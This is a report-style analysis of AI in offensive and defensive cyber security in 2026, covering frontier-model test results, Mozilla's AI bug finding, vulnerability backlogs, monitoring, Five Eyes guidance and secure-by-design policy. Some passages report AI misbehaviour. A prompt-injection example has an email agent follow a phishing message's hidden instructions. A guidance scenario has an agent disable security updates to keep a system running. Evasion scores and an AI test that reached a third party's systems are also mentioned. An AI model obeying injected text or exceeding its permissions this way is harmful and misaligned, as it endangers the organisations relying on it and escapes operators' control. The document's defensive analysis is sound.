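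The results provide much less evidence about monitoring. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no staff watching for the attack and responding to it, so AISI did not test whether a model could stay hidden or keep its access while people tried to remove it. The AI security company Irregular had measured evasion separately in September. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evasion, only slightly above the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, although the score for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 85% to 100%.

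Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets, which seems to conflict with AISI's result. The tests used different targets, and the head start in Zero Energy may explain part of the difference. "Hardened" has no fixed meaning, so Irregular's finding should not much reassure a company that uses the word about its own network.

NCSC-UK responded to the Zero Energy results on the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that fall short of official standards. It cautioned against concluding that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, and expected defenders to be able to detect such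 attacks. It told organisations to keep tested backups, rehearse their response and ask whether they can isolate and recover each internet-facing system.

Detection helps only if someone acts on it before the attack is over. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. An attack at that pace that began at 10 p.m. on a Friday would end at 3.18 a.m. on Saturday, and one at the median pace would end that afternoon. In either case, the dental chain with the rehearsed plan would have hours to spare, while the other chain would not find out until Monday.

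Attackers may not need a closed model for much longer. AISI found that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the maker's safeguards, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. KBY Technologies reports that NCSC-UK expects open models to match the Astra models' abilities during 2027, so a company that rehearses its plan once a year may rehearse it only once more before then.

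## Using AI for defence

The Five Eyes cyber security agencies argued in June 2026 that defenders must use AI because attackers already do. This doesn't follow on its own, because a tool that helps attackers doesn't necessarily help defenders. AI helps defenders only if they use it to find a flaw before an attacker does, or to notice an intruder sooner, and then act on what they learn. The agencies wrote that their four uses of AI (finding flaws, improving software, monitoring and response) reduce the cost and impact of incidents, but gave no figures. During 2026, defenders published much evidence about finding flaws but very little about monitoring and response.

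### Finding flaws and improving software

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had experimented with AI code reviews for several years. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that early attempts, with models such as GPT-4, raised too many false alarms to be practical. Since then the models have improved, and Mozilla has built a harness, which is software that gives a model tools and tests its conclusions. The process works roughly like this:

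1. Staff choose a part of the browser's code, and the harness tells the model that it contains a bug.
2. The model works out how the code might fail and writes a test, such as a web page meant to trigger the failure.
3. The harness runs the test and discards any idea that the model can't demonstrate.
4. Mozilla checks the remaining bugs against known ones, so that engineers don't investigate the same bug twice.
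5. Engineers write a fix for each bug, review it and test it.

Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 security flaws that Mozilla had found with Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means that ordinary use, such as opening a web page, could trigger the flaw. Across all its April releases, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code, and others sorted reports and tested fixes.

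The count of 271 flaws overstates how many ways there were to take over a computer. Firefox runs each website's code in a sandbox, a closed-off area with few powers, so an attacker usually has to combine several flaws to do real harm. Mozilla also rates most bugs by the kind of crash they cause, without checking whether anyone could build a working exploit. Mythos helped by finding bugs faster and in greater numbers, but according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Mozilla hadn't seen one that an elite human researcher couldn't have found.

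According to Mozilla's logs, the model repeatedly tried one route out of the sandbox that human researchers had used in the past. It failed every time because Mozilla had changed the browser's design to close off the whole route instead of fixing each bug separately. This is some of the best evidence that older defensive work is still effective against a frontier model.

The signatories' second use is for developers to check new code with the same method before releasing it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* gives an invented scenario in which a developer adds a feature that stores whatever a user types without checking it. The feature works, so it passes an ordinary test, but an AI reviewer warns that an attacker could use it to insert malicious data. A similar reviewer might also have noticed that the dental clinic's booking software never checks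 who is requesting a patient's page. Fixing that before release would have spared the forty clinics a patch and a morning's outage. Mozilla plans to scan each change to Firefox as its developers submit it.

Someone who knows what the software is for still has to judge the warnings. For example, an AI reviewer might flag a head-office page that shows every clinic's records, and only the software's maker can say whether that is a mistake.

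### More findings than people can fix

Anthropic reported that by May 2026 software security was limited mainly by how fast people could verify, report and patch flaws, and no longer by how fast they could find them. The company uses Claude models to look for flaws in open-source software, which anyone may inspect and reuse and volunteers often maintain. The Anthropic (2026) dashboard shows how far the findings had progressed by 2 November.

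| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. The eventual share will be higher, because some of the reports were only days old and Anthropic doesn't hear about every fix. Not all the reports went through every stage in the table. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them straight to maintainers without an outside review, sometimes at the maintainers' request, and those may include false alarms.

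The outside firms confirmed 94% of what they reviewed, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that "confirmed" includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. In November the company lowered three of its totals, mainly because many reported findings were duplicates. Maintainers have to read each duplicate report, even when it is correct.

The models are worse at judging how serious a flaw is. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells vulnerability data, but Anthropic's own figures also suggest that the models overrate severity. In May, reviewers confirmed a high or critical rating for 62% of the flaws that Mythos Preview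 had rated high or critical. A team that fixed flaws in the order the AI suggested would spend a lot of its time on minor ones.

Garrity also says Mythos reported five vulnerabilities in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability. Five findings are too few to contradict the 94%, but they show what a single maintainer may experience.

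Some open-source maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they needed more time to write patches. Companies have done much better at patching code they own. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool called Claude Security, customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the difference to businesses fixing their own code with paid staff, while open-source fixes depend largely on volunteers. That explanation is sensible, though Anthropic sells the tool and so has an interest in the comparison.

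A backlog of unfixed flaws is dangerous because other people can find them too. Garrity counted 18 cases in which maintainers had patched a flaw before Anthropic reported it, so somebody else had probably found it first. An attacker with a similar model could also find flaws this way. If a company's scan turns up 300 real flaws and its developers can fix 10 a week, the last one stays open for 30 weeks. The company should therefore decide who will fix the flaws before it runs the scan.

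### Monitoring and response

A monitoring tool learns what is normal on a network, such as when each employee logs in and how many files they open, and raises an alarm when something differs. ASD's *Opportunities* guidance described how AI can add to this by combining signs from several systems. A login at an odd hour or a large download means little by itself, but the two together may justify a phone call. The AI gathers the related records and ranks the alarms, and an analyst investigates the top ones.

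False alarms are a serious problem because real attacks are rare. Suppose the dental chain's tool checks 10,000 events a day and wrongly flags one harmless event in a thousand. That makes 10 false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year. If attackers set off two alarms a year, only about one alarm in 1,800 is real. At 15 minutes each, checking the false alarms takes a technician two and a half hours a day, and after a month most technicians would stop looking closely.

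If an AI system correctly closes 95% of the false alarms, about 180 a year remain, or one every two days, which a technician can manage. But if it also closes one of the two real alarms, the chain may never find out. ASD therefore advised organisations to test such tools on their own systems, with incomplete data and simulated attacks, rather than rely on a vendor's demonstration. It also warned about analysts who trust the tool so much that they stop checking it.

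Attackers can also target the tool itself. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read. The joint guidance on AI agents that the Australian Signals Directorate released on 1 May gives the example of an email-monitoring agent that follows instructions in a phishing message and downloads malicious software. A tool that reads logs has the same weakness, because attackers can influence what appears in a log.

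Faster response has the largest potential benefit of AI's defensive uses, and also the largest risk. In the invented Friday-night attack on the dental chain, the technician took half an hour to close the receptionist's account. An AI system with permission to suspend accounts could have done it in seconds. If it suspended the account by mistake, the receptionist would have to phone someone to get back in. But mistakenly disconnecting the booking system on a Monday morning could close all forty clinics and cost up to £60,000 a day, so a person should approve any decision to disconnect it.

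AI can also help with the slower work after an alarm, such as assembling a timeline from thousands of log entries, drafting updates for executives or suggesting the order in which to restore systems. The technician still has to check the timeline against the logs, because a model may fill gaps with plausible but false events.

There is little public evidence of how much any of this helps. Anthropic reported in May that its model Mythos Preview had helped a partner bank detect and stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million, after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. This is a single case, reported by the model's maker. ASD's monitoring scenario, in which analysts respond faster and feel less overloaded, is illustrative and includes no measurements. ASD told buyers to ask vendors for evidence from real operations, such as changes in the average time to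 detect an attack. The claim of lower costs is plausible but remains unproven until vendors publish such figures.

### Two sets of advice on AI

The same six agencies had been much more cautious in their 1 May guidance on AI agents. They recommended using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and told organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, "especially to sensitive data or critical systems". They also told organisations to put resilience and the ability to reverse mistakes ahead of efficiency, and to consider whether they could drop a repetitive task instead of automating it.

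Taken literally, this rules out much of what the June signatories recommended. Security work is almost always sensitive, since it involves reading logs and email, knowing which flaws are still unfixed and sometimes shutting systems down. In an example from the May guidance, an organisation tells an agent to keep a system running as much as possible, and the agent disables security updates because they require restarts.

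Part of the conflict disappears because the May guidance covers only agents, which take actions, while many security tools just read and report. A program that ranks alarms for an analyst isn't an agent, but a system that responds to attacks by itself clearly is. So are the best tools for finding flaws, such as Mozilla's, which plans and runs its own tests. Mozilla's system still fits the spirit of the May guidance because it runs on temporary machines and examines source code that is already public, and people write and approve the fixes.

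ASD's *Opportunities* guidance, first published on 27 May, offers a way to reconcile the two positions.

| | Agent guidance, 1 May | June statement | *Opportunities* guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable tasks | Low-risk and non-sensitive only | Four security uses, with no limits | Every stage of security work, from listing systems to recovery |
| Access | Never broad or unrestricted | No advice | As little as the tool needs |
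| Acting without approval | Start with little freedom and increase it in stages | No advice | Only for narrow, pre-approved actions that staff can reverse |
| Role of people | Approve actions with serious consequences | No advice | The same, and remain accountable for the results |

The *Opportunities* guidance limits what an AI system may do by itself rather than which tasks it may work on, which is a change from the May guidance. A system may work on something as sensitive as a live attack as long as it can't take drastic action by itself. This rule is more useful to defenders, who have hardly any low-risk work to give an agent. ASD nonetheless referred readers to the May guidance as if the two agreed.

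ASD didn't apply its own rule consistently. In another scenario, a team that tests the organisation's defences gives an AI model "relatively broad permissions" to find how minor weaknesses combine. The model needs to view much of the network to do this, but an attacker who took it over would learn every route in. The agencies could have resolved this by distinguishing permission to read from permission to change things, and by advising organisations to keep the results secret.

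In July, after an AI test reached a third party's systems, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to start agents on lower-risk uses and gradually give them more freedom. It still said agents could be a "force multiplier" for defenders. On 11 August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the stricter advice for individuals, which is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

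A day later the *Opportunities* guidance became joint advice. It connects the May warning about agents with the June statement's appeal to use AI. NCSC-NZ's *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence* (2026) and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on opportunities for artificial intelligence in cyber defence* both list the Australian, Canadian, New Zealand and British agencies as authors. Neither CISA nor the NSA took part, although the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services* lists both as partners in the May guidance. The announcements don't explain their absence. Both US agencies had signed the June statement, so they presumably don't object to defensive AI in general.

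### Do defenders need the best models?

In its June policy advisory, Australia's Department of Home Affairs told government bodies that they can protect themselves without the top AI models, iTnews reported. It directed them to the Essential Eight and the government's security manual, and official advice was to adopt AI in the medium term, after the basics. NCSC New Zealand told its country's agencies the same on 4 June. This advice makes sense for departments that mostly run software written by others, because they can disconnect a server or install a patch without AI.

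In July the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) went further, claiming that a good harness around mid-tier models can produce results comparable to the top models'. It cited recent benchmark results and listed five harnesses, some free to download. One of its examples, Microsoft's MDASH, is weak support for this claim because it runs on frontier models. MDASH coordinates more than 100 specialised agents and has helped find flaws in Windows. Microsoft released 206 patches in June, its largest monthly batch ever, but ASD didn't say how many of the patched flaws MDASH had found.

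Firefox is a better test, and the result is mixed. Mozilla used Claude Opus 4.6, which was publicly available, to find what it called an impressive number of unknown flaws. But according to Anthropic, Mozilla fixed more than ten times as many flaws in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. The better model doesn't explain the whole difference, because Mozilla was also improving its harness during those months. Mozilla could switch models easily because it had already built the rest of the system, which is a good reason for other software makers to start with whatever model they can get.

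Access to the best models can also disappear without warning. *Australia's prudential regulator warns of frontier AI cyber risks* (Maguire, 2026) reports that, after the US export controls of June 2026, the Australian regulator APRA warned financial firms about relying on AI providers abroad. OpenAI has since agreed to give verified Australian defenders advanced tools, which improves their access but still leaves them dependent on a foreign provider. ASD advised organisations to test how their security work would continue if an AI tool failed. A company that relies on one foreign model to sort its alarms would need to keep enough trained staff to sort them by hand for a while.

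### Is this an arms race?

The main criticism of the June statement is that it warned of a threat from AI while urging companies to adopt AI. *Five Eyes Warns of AI Threat, Urges Companies to Adopt AI* (Berger, 2026), published in the American Conservative the same day, quoted the Financial Times' view that the agencies were in effect describing "an arms race between targets and adversaries" without making clear what governments were doing. Commercial interests strengthen the criticism, because the companies that develop models capable of attacks also sell defences against them, and ASD consulted Anthropic, Cisco, Microsoft and OpenAI on its July update.

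The signatories had partly answered this by warning against simply collecting tools and asking organisations to use AI alongside the five practical actions, not in place of them. Refusing to use AI also doesn't protect a company from attackers who use it. This reply is convincing for software makers, who can point to thousands of repaired flaws. It is weaker for a company considering an AI monitoring service, because the agencies have offered it scenarios instead of results.

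An arms race may favour defenders in the long run. Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, argued that a program's defects are finite and that defenders can "finally find them all", The Next Web reported. If that is true, every fix permanently reduces the number of flaws attackers can use, until none are left. But developers keep adding code, and Mozilla wrote in May that it hadn't yet found all the hidden flaws in Firefox. The backlog suggests that open-source projects with few volunteers are a long way from fixing all of theirs.

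Futurescot has since reported that NCSC-UK and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology are launching a national "Cyber Shield". "Red" AI agents would search important networks for weaknesses, and "blue" agents would detect and contain attacks in real time. The project is still mostly a plan, and parts of it need more research, such as AI reliable enough to make live changes safely at scale. Using agents this way is very far from "low-risk and non-sensitive", so NCSC-UK will need to test them to a much higher standard than its May advice assumed.

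Berger also raised a concern on behalf of civil libertarians, that governments could use tools for detecting intruders against journalists and dissidents. Employers could misuse such tools on a smaller scale, because software that learns how each employee normally behaves also keeps a detailed record of that behaviour. ASD advised organisations to restrict what data AI tools can read and to ask vendors what data they keep. This reduces the risk but doesn't stop an employer from misusing its own records.

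### Organisations without security staff

The Five Eyes cyber security agencies addressed their appeal to small and medium businesses as well as large ones. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) wrote the more detailed *Opportunities* guidance only for large organisations, infrastructure operators and government. ASD and its New Zealand counterpart published a guide for small firms in January, but Cyber Daily's *ASD releases guide for small businesses combating AI scams* (2026) describes it as covering the risks of adopting AI, not the use of AI for defence.

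In July ASD wrote that "organisations of all sizes" can use AI to find and fix flaws in their own systems or software. This is technically true, since some harnesses are free, but someone has to install the harness, pay for the model's computing time, check the findings and repair the flaws. The dental chain didn't write its booking software and can't change it. If a technician found a flaw in it, the most useful response would be to report the flaw to the maker and take the affected page offline.

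Small organisations will mostly get defensive AI through products they already pay for, such as an email service that filters out phishing, or by hiring a company that monitors security alerts for many clients. A shared service suits the dental chain because its technician can't monitor alerts every night. The chain still has to decide what the provider may do without calling first, and who will answer when it calls.

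The *Opportunities* guidance includes 38 questions for vendors, far too many for a firm with one technician. Three of them would cover most of what the chain needs to know: what results the product has achieved in real use, what happens to security if the AI fails, and what the vendor does with customers' data. A technician with only a few spare hours a week would probably do better to spend them on passkeys and an offline backup than on any new AI tool. Australia recommended the same order of priorities to its own government.

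## What was asked of software makers

All five practical actions are tasks for software users. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies said little to software makers beyond the words "including vendors" and the principle that security by design and by default "must become standard practice – not an aspiration". The same six agencies had explained "by design" and "by default" at length three years earlier, in guidance for software makers.

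### What the two terms mean

CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, the joint guidance of 13 April 2023, describes a product as secure by design if its maker built it to protect reasonably well against attackers trying to access devices, data and connected systems. A product is secure by default if it resists the most common attacks as soon as the customer switches it on, with no extra steps or charge.

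Memory-safe programming languages are the usual example of security by design. A program in an older language such as C might set aside room in memory for a name of 64 characters. If someone sends 200 characters and the programmer forgot to check the length, the other 136 overwrite whatever is stored next to the name. A skilled attacker can choose those characters so that the computer runs the attacker's instructions. In a memory-safe language, the same mistake usually causes only an error message or a crash, because the language checks the length automatically. The agencies listed C#, Rust, Ruby, Java, Go and Swift as examples of memory-safe languages. One of the PHP2Shell flaws of October 2026 was a memory error of this general kind. It left PHP, whose core is written in C, pointing at an earlier visitor's memory.

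A safer language wouldn't have helped the dental clinic, because a programmer using Rust can forget to check who is requesting a page as easily as one using C. The maker could instead give its programmers a shared component that refuses every request unless a rule allows it. If a programmer forgets the rule, nobody can open the page, and someone will notice in the first test.

Security by default is mostly about settings and prices. Suppose the maker of the window company's cutting-line controller ships every unit with the password "admin". Anyone who has read the manual can then log in to any controller whose owner hasn't changed the password. The maker could print a different random password on each unit, or make the buyer choose one before the machine will run.

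The agencies wanted software makers to turn security logging on by default and include it in the basic price. If a maker sells these logs only in a premium package, customers who buy the basic one go without them. The agencies also encouraged makers to automate updates. If updates install themselves unless the customer turns them off, a customer who forgets about them still gets the patches.

Many makers do the opposite, choosing convenient settings and publishing a "hardening guide" that tells customers how to make the product safer. Every customer then has to find, understand and apply the guide at its own expense.

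### The 2023 guidance

Besides the six agencies, the FBI, a second New Zealand body and the cyber security agencies of Germany and the Netherlands put their names to the April guidance. CISA's October 2023 edition added Norway, South Korea, Israel, Japan, Singapore, the Czech Republic and a network of incident response teams in the Americas. Both editions rest on three principles:

1. Makers take ownership of their customers' security outcomes.
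2. They practise "radical transparency and accountability".
3. Their senior executives lead the effort.

The April wording of the first principle began with the point that the burden "should not fall solely" on customers. In October the agencies put the maker's duty first and explained what an outcome is. Adding a second login step is an effort, but the outcome depends on how many customers use it. The agencies therefore asked makers to publish usage figures for such features, the share of customers on the latest version, and a plan for moving to memory-safe languages. They also warned against judging a maker by its number of published vulnerabilities, since a company that looks harder will find more.

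In 2023 the agencies wanted software makers to spare customers constant "monitoring, routine updates, and damage control", but in June 2026 they asked customers to do more of all three. These requests are compatible, because customers have to protect the products they already own while makers improve the next ones. But the June statement alone gives directors little indication that the agencies thought makers should do much of this work.

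The agencies admitted that their approach may raise development costs, that small software makers may struggle with it, and that secure-by-design products will still have flaws. But they expected makers to save on maintenance and patching in the long run. In a follow-up announced in the *Joint Advisory* from New Zealand's NCSC, agencies from the five countries urged software makers' executives to adopt plans for memory safety.

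### CISA's voluntary pledge

CISA turned some of this into a pledge in May 2024. Microsoft and Google were among the first 68 companies to sign, according to GovCIO Media's *68 Software Firms Sign CISA's Secure-by-Design Pledge*. Signatories promise to make a good-faith effort towards seven goals in the year after signing. The table gives one example for each goal from CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge*.

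| Goal | Example of what a maker can do |
|---|---|
| More use of multi-factor authentication | Switch it on by default |
| Fewer default passwords | Give each product its own random starting password |
| Fewer flaws of a whole type | Write new products in memory-safe languages |
| More customers installing patches | Make automatic updates the default |
| A vulnerability disclosure policy | Promise not to sue researchers who test products in good faith |
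| Better public records of flaws | State the underlying type of error in every record |
| Evidence of intrusions | Include logs in the basic product and, for cloud services, keep them for six months |

A company can keep this promise without achieving much. It can start with a few products and a single type of flaw, and if it makes no measurable progress, CISA only encourages it to explain what it tried. CISA does not enforce the pledge or check whether signatories keep it. The pledge covers business software and cloud services but not physical products, so the maker of the cutting-line controller could sign it and still ship the controller with "admin" as the default login.

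In The Record's *CISA's Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress*, Cable, who helped lead the work at CISA, said six months after the pledge's launch that it had exceeded expectations. By June 2026 it had 367 signatories, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal*. That number shows that the pledge is popular, but not that the products are safer.

The people who built the programme have left. Cable left in January 2025, and his colleagues Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek announced their departures on 21 April, MeriTalk reported. CISA's acting director at the time, Bridget Bean, told CyberScoop that the agency's approach would "evolve" but its commitment to the principles remained. CISA kept promoting them, for instance in its *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), a list of common programming errors. But it has fewer people to do so, and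 in October *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026) described the agency as still recovering from major workforce cuts. In November Lord and Zabierek started their own software safety organisation, *CISA's former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported.

CISA's data suggest that software makers still have a lot to do. In August 2026 the agency published a review of vulnerabilities from fiscal years 2024 and 2025. According to Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026), 41.5% of the entries in the KEV catalog involve "stubborn" weaknesses, types of error that have been on the annual list of the worst nearly every year since 2019. Three of the ten most common types already met the definition of "unforgivable" that the research organisation MITRE proposed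 in 2007, which is a well-documented mistake that is trivial to exploit.

Help Net Security concluded that years of voluntary pledges had underdelivered. The 41.5% figure doesn't prove that, because many flaws in the catalog are in code that makers wrote long before 2024. A fair test would compare new products from companies that signed with new products from companies that didn't.

### Requests to makers in 2026

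The agencies asked more of software makers in their separate notices than in the June statement. On 9 April the Australian Signals Directorate told organisations that develop software to build it securely by design and by default, and to consider using frontier models to strengthen code before release. In its "patch wave" notice of 1 May, NCSC-UK asked technology companies to reduce their backlog of security work through memory safety and containment, according to Computer Weekly's *UK's NCSC warns of 'wave of patches'*. Its reason was that patching alone won't solve every problem, as iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'* also reported.

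Containment means building a product in compartments, so that an attacker who takes over one part can't reach the rest. Firefox's sandbox is an example. Hardware can help too. In April 2023 the agencies recommended CHERI, a processor technology described by the University of Cambridge. It enforces limits on memory use in the chip itself, so it can protect programs written in older languages.

The Australian and British requests complement each other. A maker can start scanning existing code with AI immediately, but someone has to fix the flaws the scan finds, and it may miss others. Memory safety also removes flaws that nobody has found, though moving a large program out of C can take years and cost a lot. AI tools that translate code should lower that cost, but the maker still has to test the result.

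Makers also need a way to receive vulnerability reports from outsiders. In July, CISA, the NSA and agencies from Britain, Japan and the Netherlands published guidance on disclosure programmes, according to *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* (Jamison, 2026). In June, CISA's acting director had signed a statement that asked defenders to patch faster, but the agency's August review put the responsibility on makers to build secure products instead of asking defenders to keep patching faster.

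### What buyers can ask for

The October 2023 guidance also addressed customers. The agencies hoped for a "secure by demand" culture, in which buyers ask makers hard questions and reward good answers. CISA later advised buyers to make security a condition of the contract. It suggested asking which types of flaw the maker has eliminated, whether phishing-resistant login is on by default, whether the price includes logs, and whether the maker provides a software bill of materials, a list of the product's components. During the PHP emergency, customers could have used such a list to see which of their products contained PHP.

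When the dental chain's booking contract is up for renewal, it could ask for six months of logs, passkey login, patches for serious flaws within 14 days, and the right to leave without penalty if the software maker misses that deadline. The maker might refuse because it knows that moving 100,000 patients' records to another system is expensive. The chain would have a better chance if it negotiated together with other dental companies, or copied terms that a large health service had already won.

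Buyers also have to check the answers, because a questionnaire alone gives them only the maker's word. On 27 August 2026, technology companies published a letter on cyber defence in the age of AI, which more than 200 have signed. It endorses three measures (coverage, speed of containment and whether fixes work) but sets no binding targets. Rob Smith argued in a CyberScoop commentary, *The Collective Cyber Defense letter wrote your next vendor questionnaire* (2026), that buyers should therefore put the measures into their vendor questionnaires. Bright Defense suggests asking companies that signed CISA's pledge what they changed afterwards, and asking the others what evidence they can offer instead. For a more thorough method, buyers can use the guide to assessing makers' practices that CIS (2026), a non-profit security organisation, updated in July with the industry group SAFECode.

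### Who should bear the burden

People who want legal duties for software makers point out that customers can't fix flawed products and can only keep patching them. The American Hospital Association quoted its own John Riggi as saying that other companies' technology accounts for the vast majority of hospitals' cyber risk and of their spending on managing vulnerabilities. Security MEA's *Secure by Design* quotes the US national cybersecurity strategy, which proposed shifting the burden of cybersecurity from small businesses and local governments to the organisations "most capable and best positioned" to reduce risk.

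There is also an economic argument for a legal duty. Suppose 500 clinics use the booking software, and each patch costs a clinic £500 in missed appointments. Four patches a year would cost the clinics £1 million in total. A redesign that made those patches unnecessary would cost the maker a one-off £400,000, which it could recover by charging each clinic £800. Each clinic would save £2,000 a year. But clinics can't see the difference before they buy, so without a legal duty on both companies, a rival could skip the redesign, charge less and win the customer.

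The opposing argument is largely that organisations have to defend the software they run now, and no law will fix it before the next attack. In RUSI's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, Aybars Tuncdogan argued that Britain can reduce most of the short-term risk by quickly adopting AI for defence. He also wrote that the country still needs secure software development, so he isn't arguing against duties for makers. CISA's August review also gives this side some support. CISA's announcement, reposted in NASCUS's *Recent Cybersecurity Alerts/Updates*, lists poor patching and the use of unsupported technology among the significant causes of break-ins, and a maker can't do much about a customer who ignores its updates.

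Under a liability law, if attackers used a flaw that the maker had patched a month earlier, a court would have to divide the blame between the maker and the customer who didn't install the patch. Makers would pass some of their legal costs on to customers, and small companies might leave the market. Volunteers who give their code away could hardly accept liability at all. These are good reasons to limit liability for makers who patch promptly and for people who work unpaid, but they don't refute the economic argument.

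Supporters of voluntary action often compare software to cars. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, wrote that better car design in the 1960s saved more lives than responding to accidents, and that such progress takes years of investment. The comparison also supports regulation, because US regulators made seat belts compulsory in new cars in 1968.

The European Union has imposed legal duties through its Cyber Resilience Act, which applies to hardware and software sold in the EU, including products from makers in the Five Eyes countries. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents through a platform run by the EU's cyber security agency, according to ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*. They must give an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours, according to itcko's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).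 In *Get Ready* (2026), Skadden expects the reports to add to the pressure on makers to fix flaws.

Such duties can also take years to apply. The Act entered into force in December 2024, but most of its requirements apply only from 11 December 2027. Products already on sale by then are generally exempt from those requirements unless the maker substantially modifies them. Many makers aren't ready even for the first stage. In a 2026 survey cited in Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026), 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the law.

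The reporting duty covers older products, including those no longer supported, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). If the window company's old gateway was on sale in the EU and its maker learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in it, the maker must warn the authorities within a day, but the Act does not require it to write a patch.
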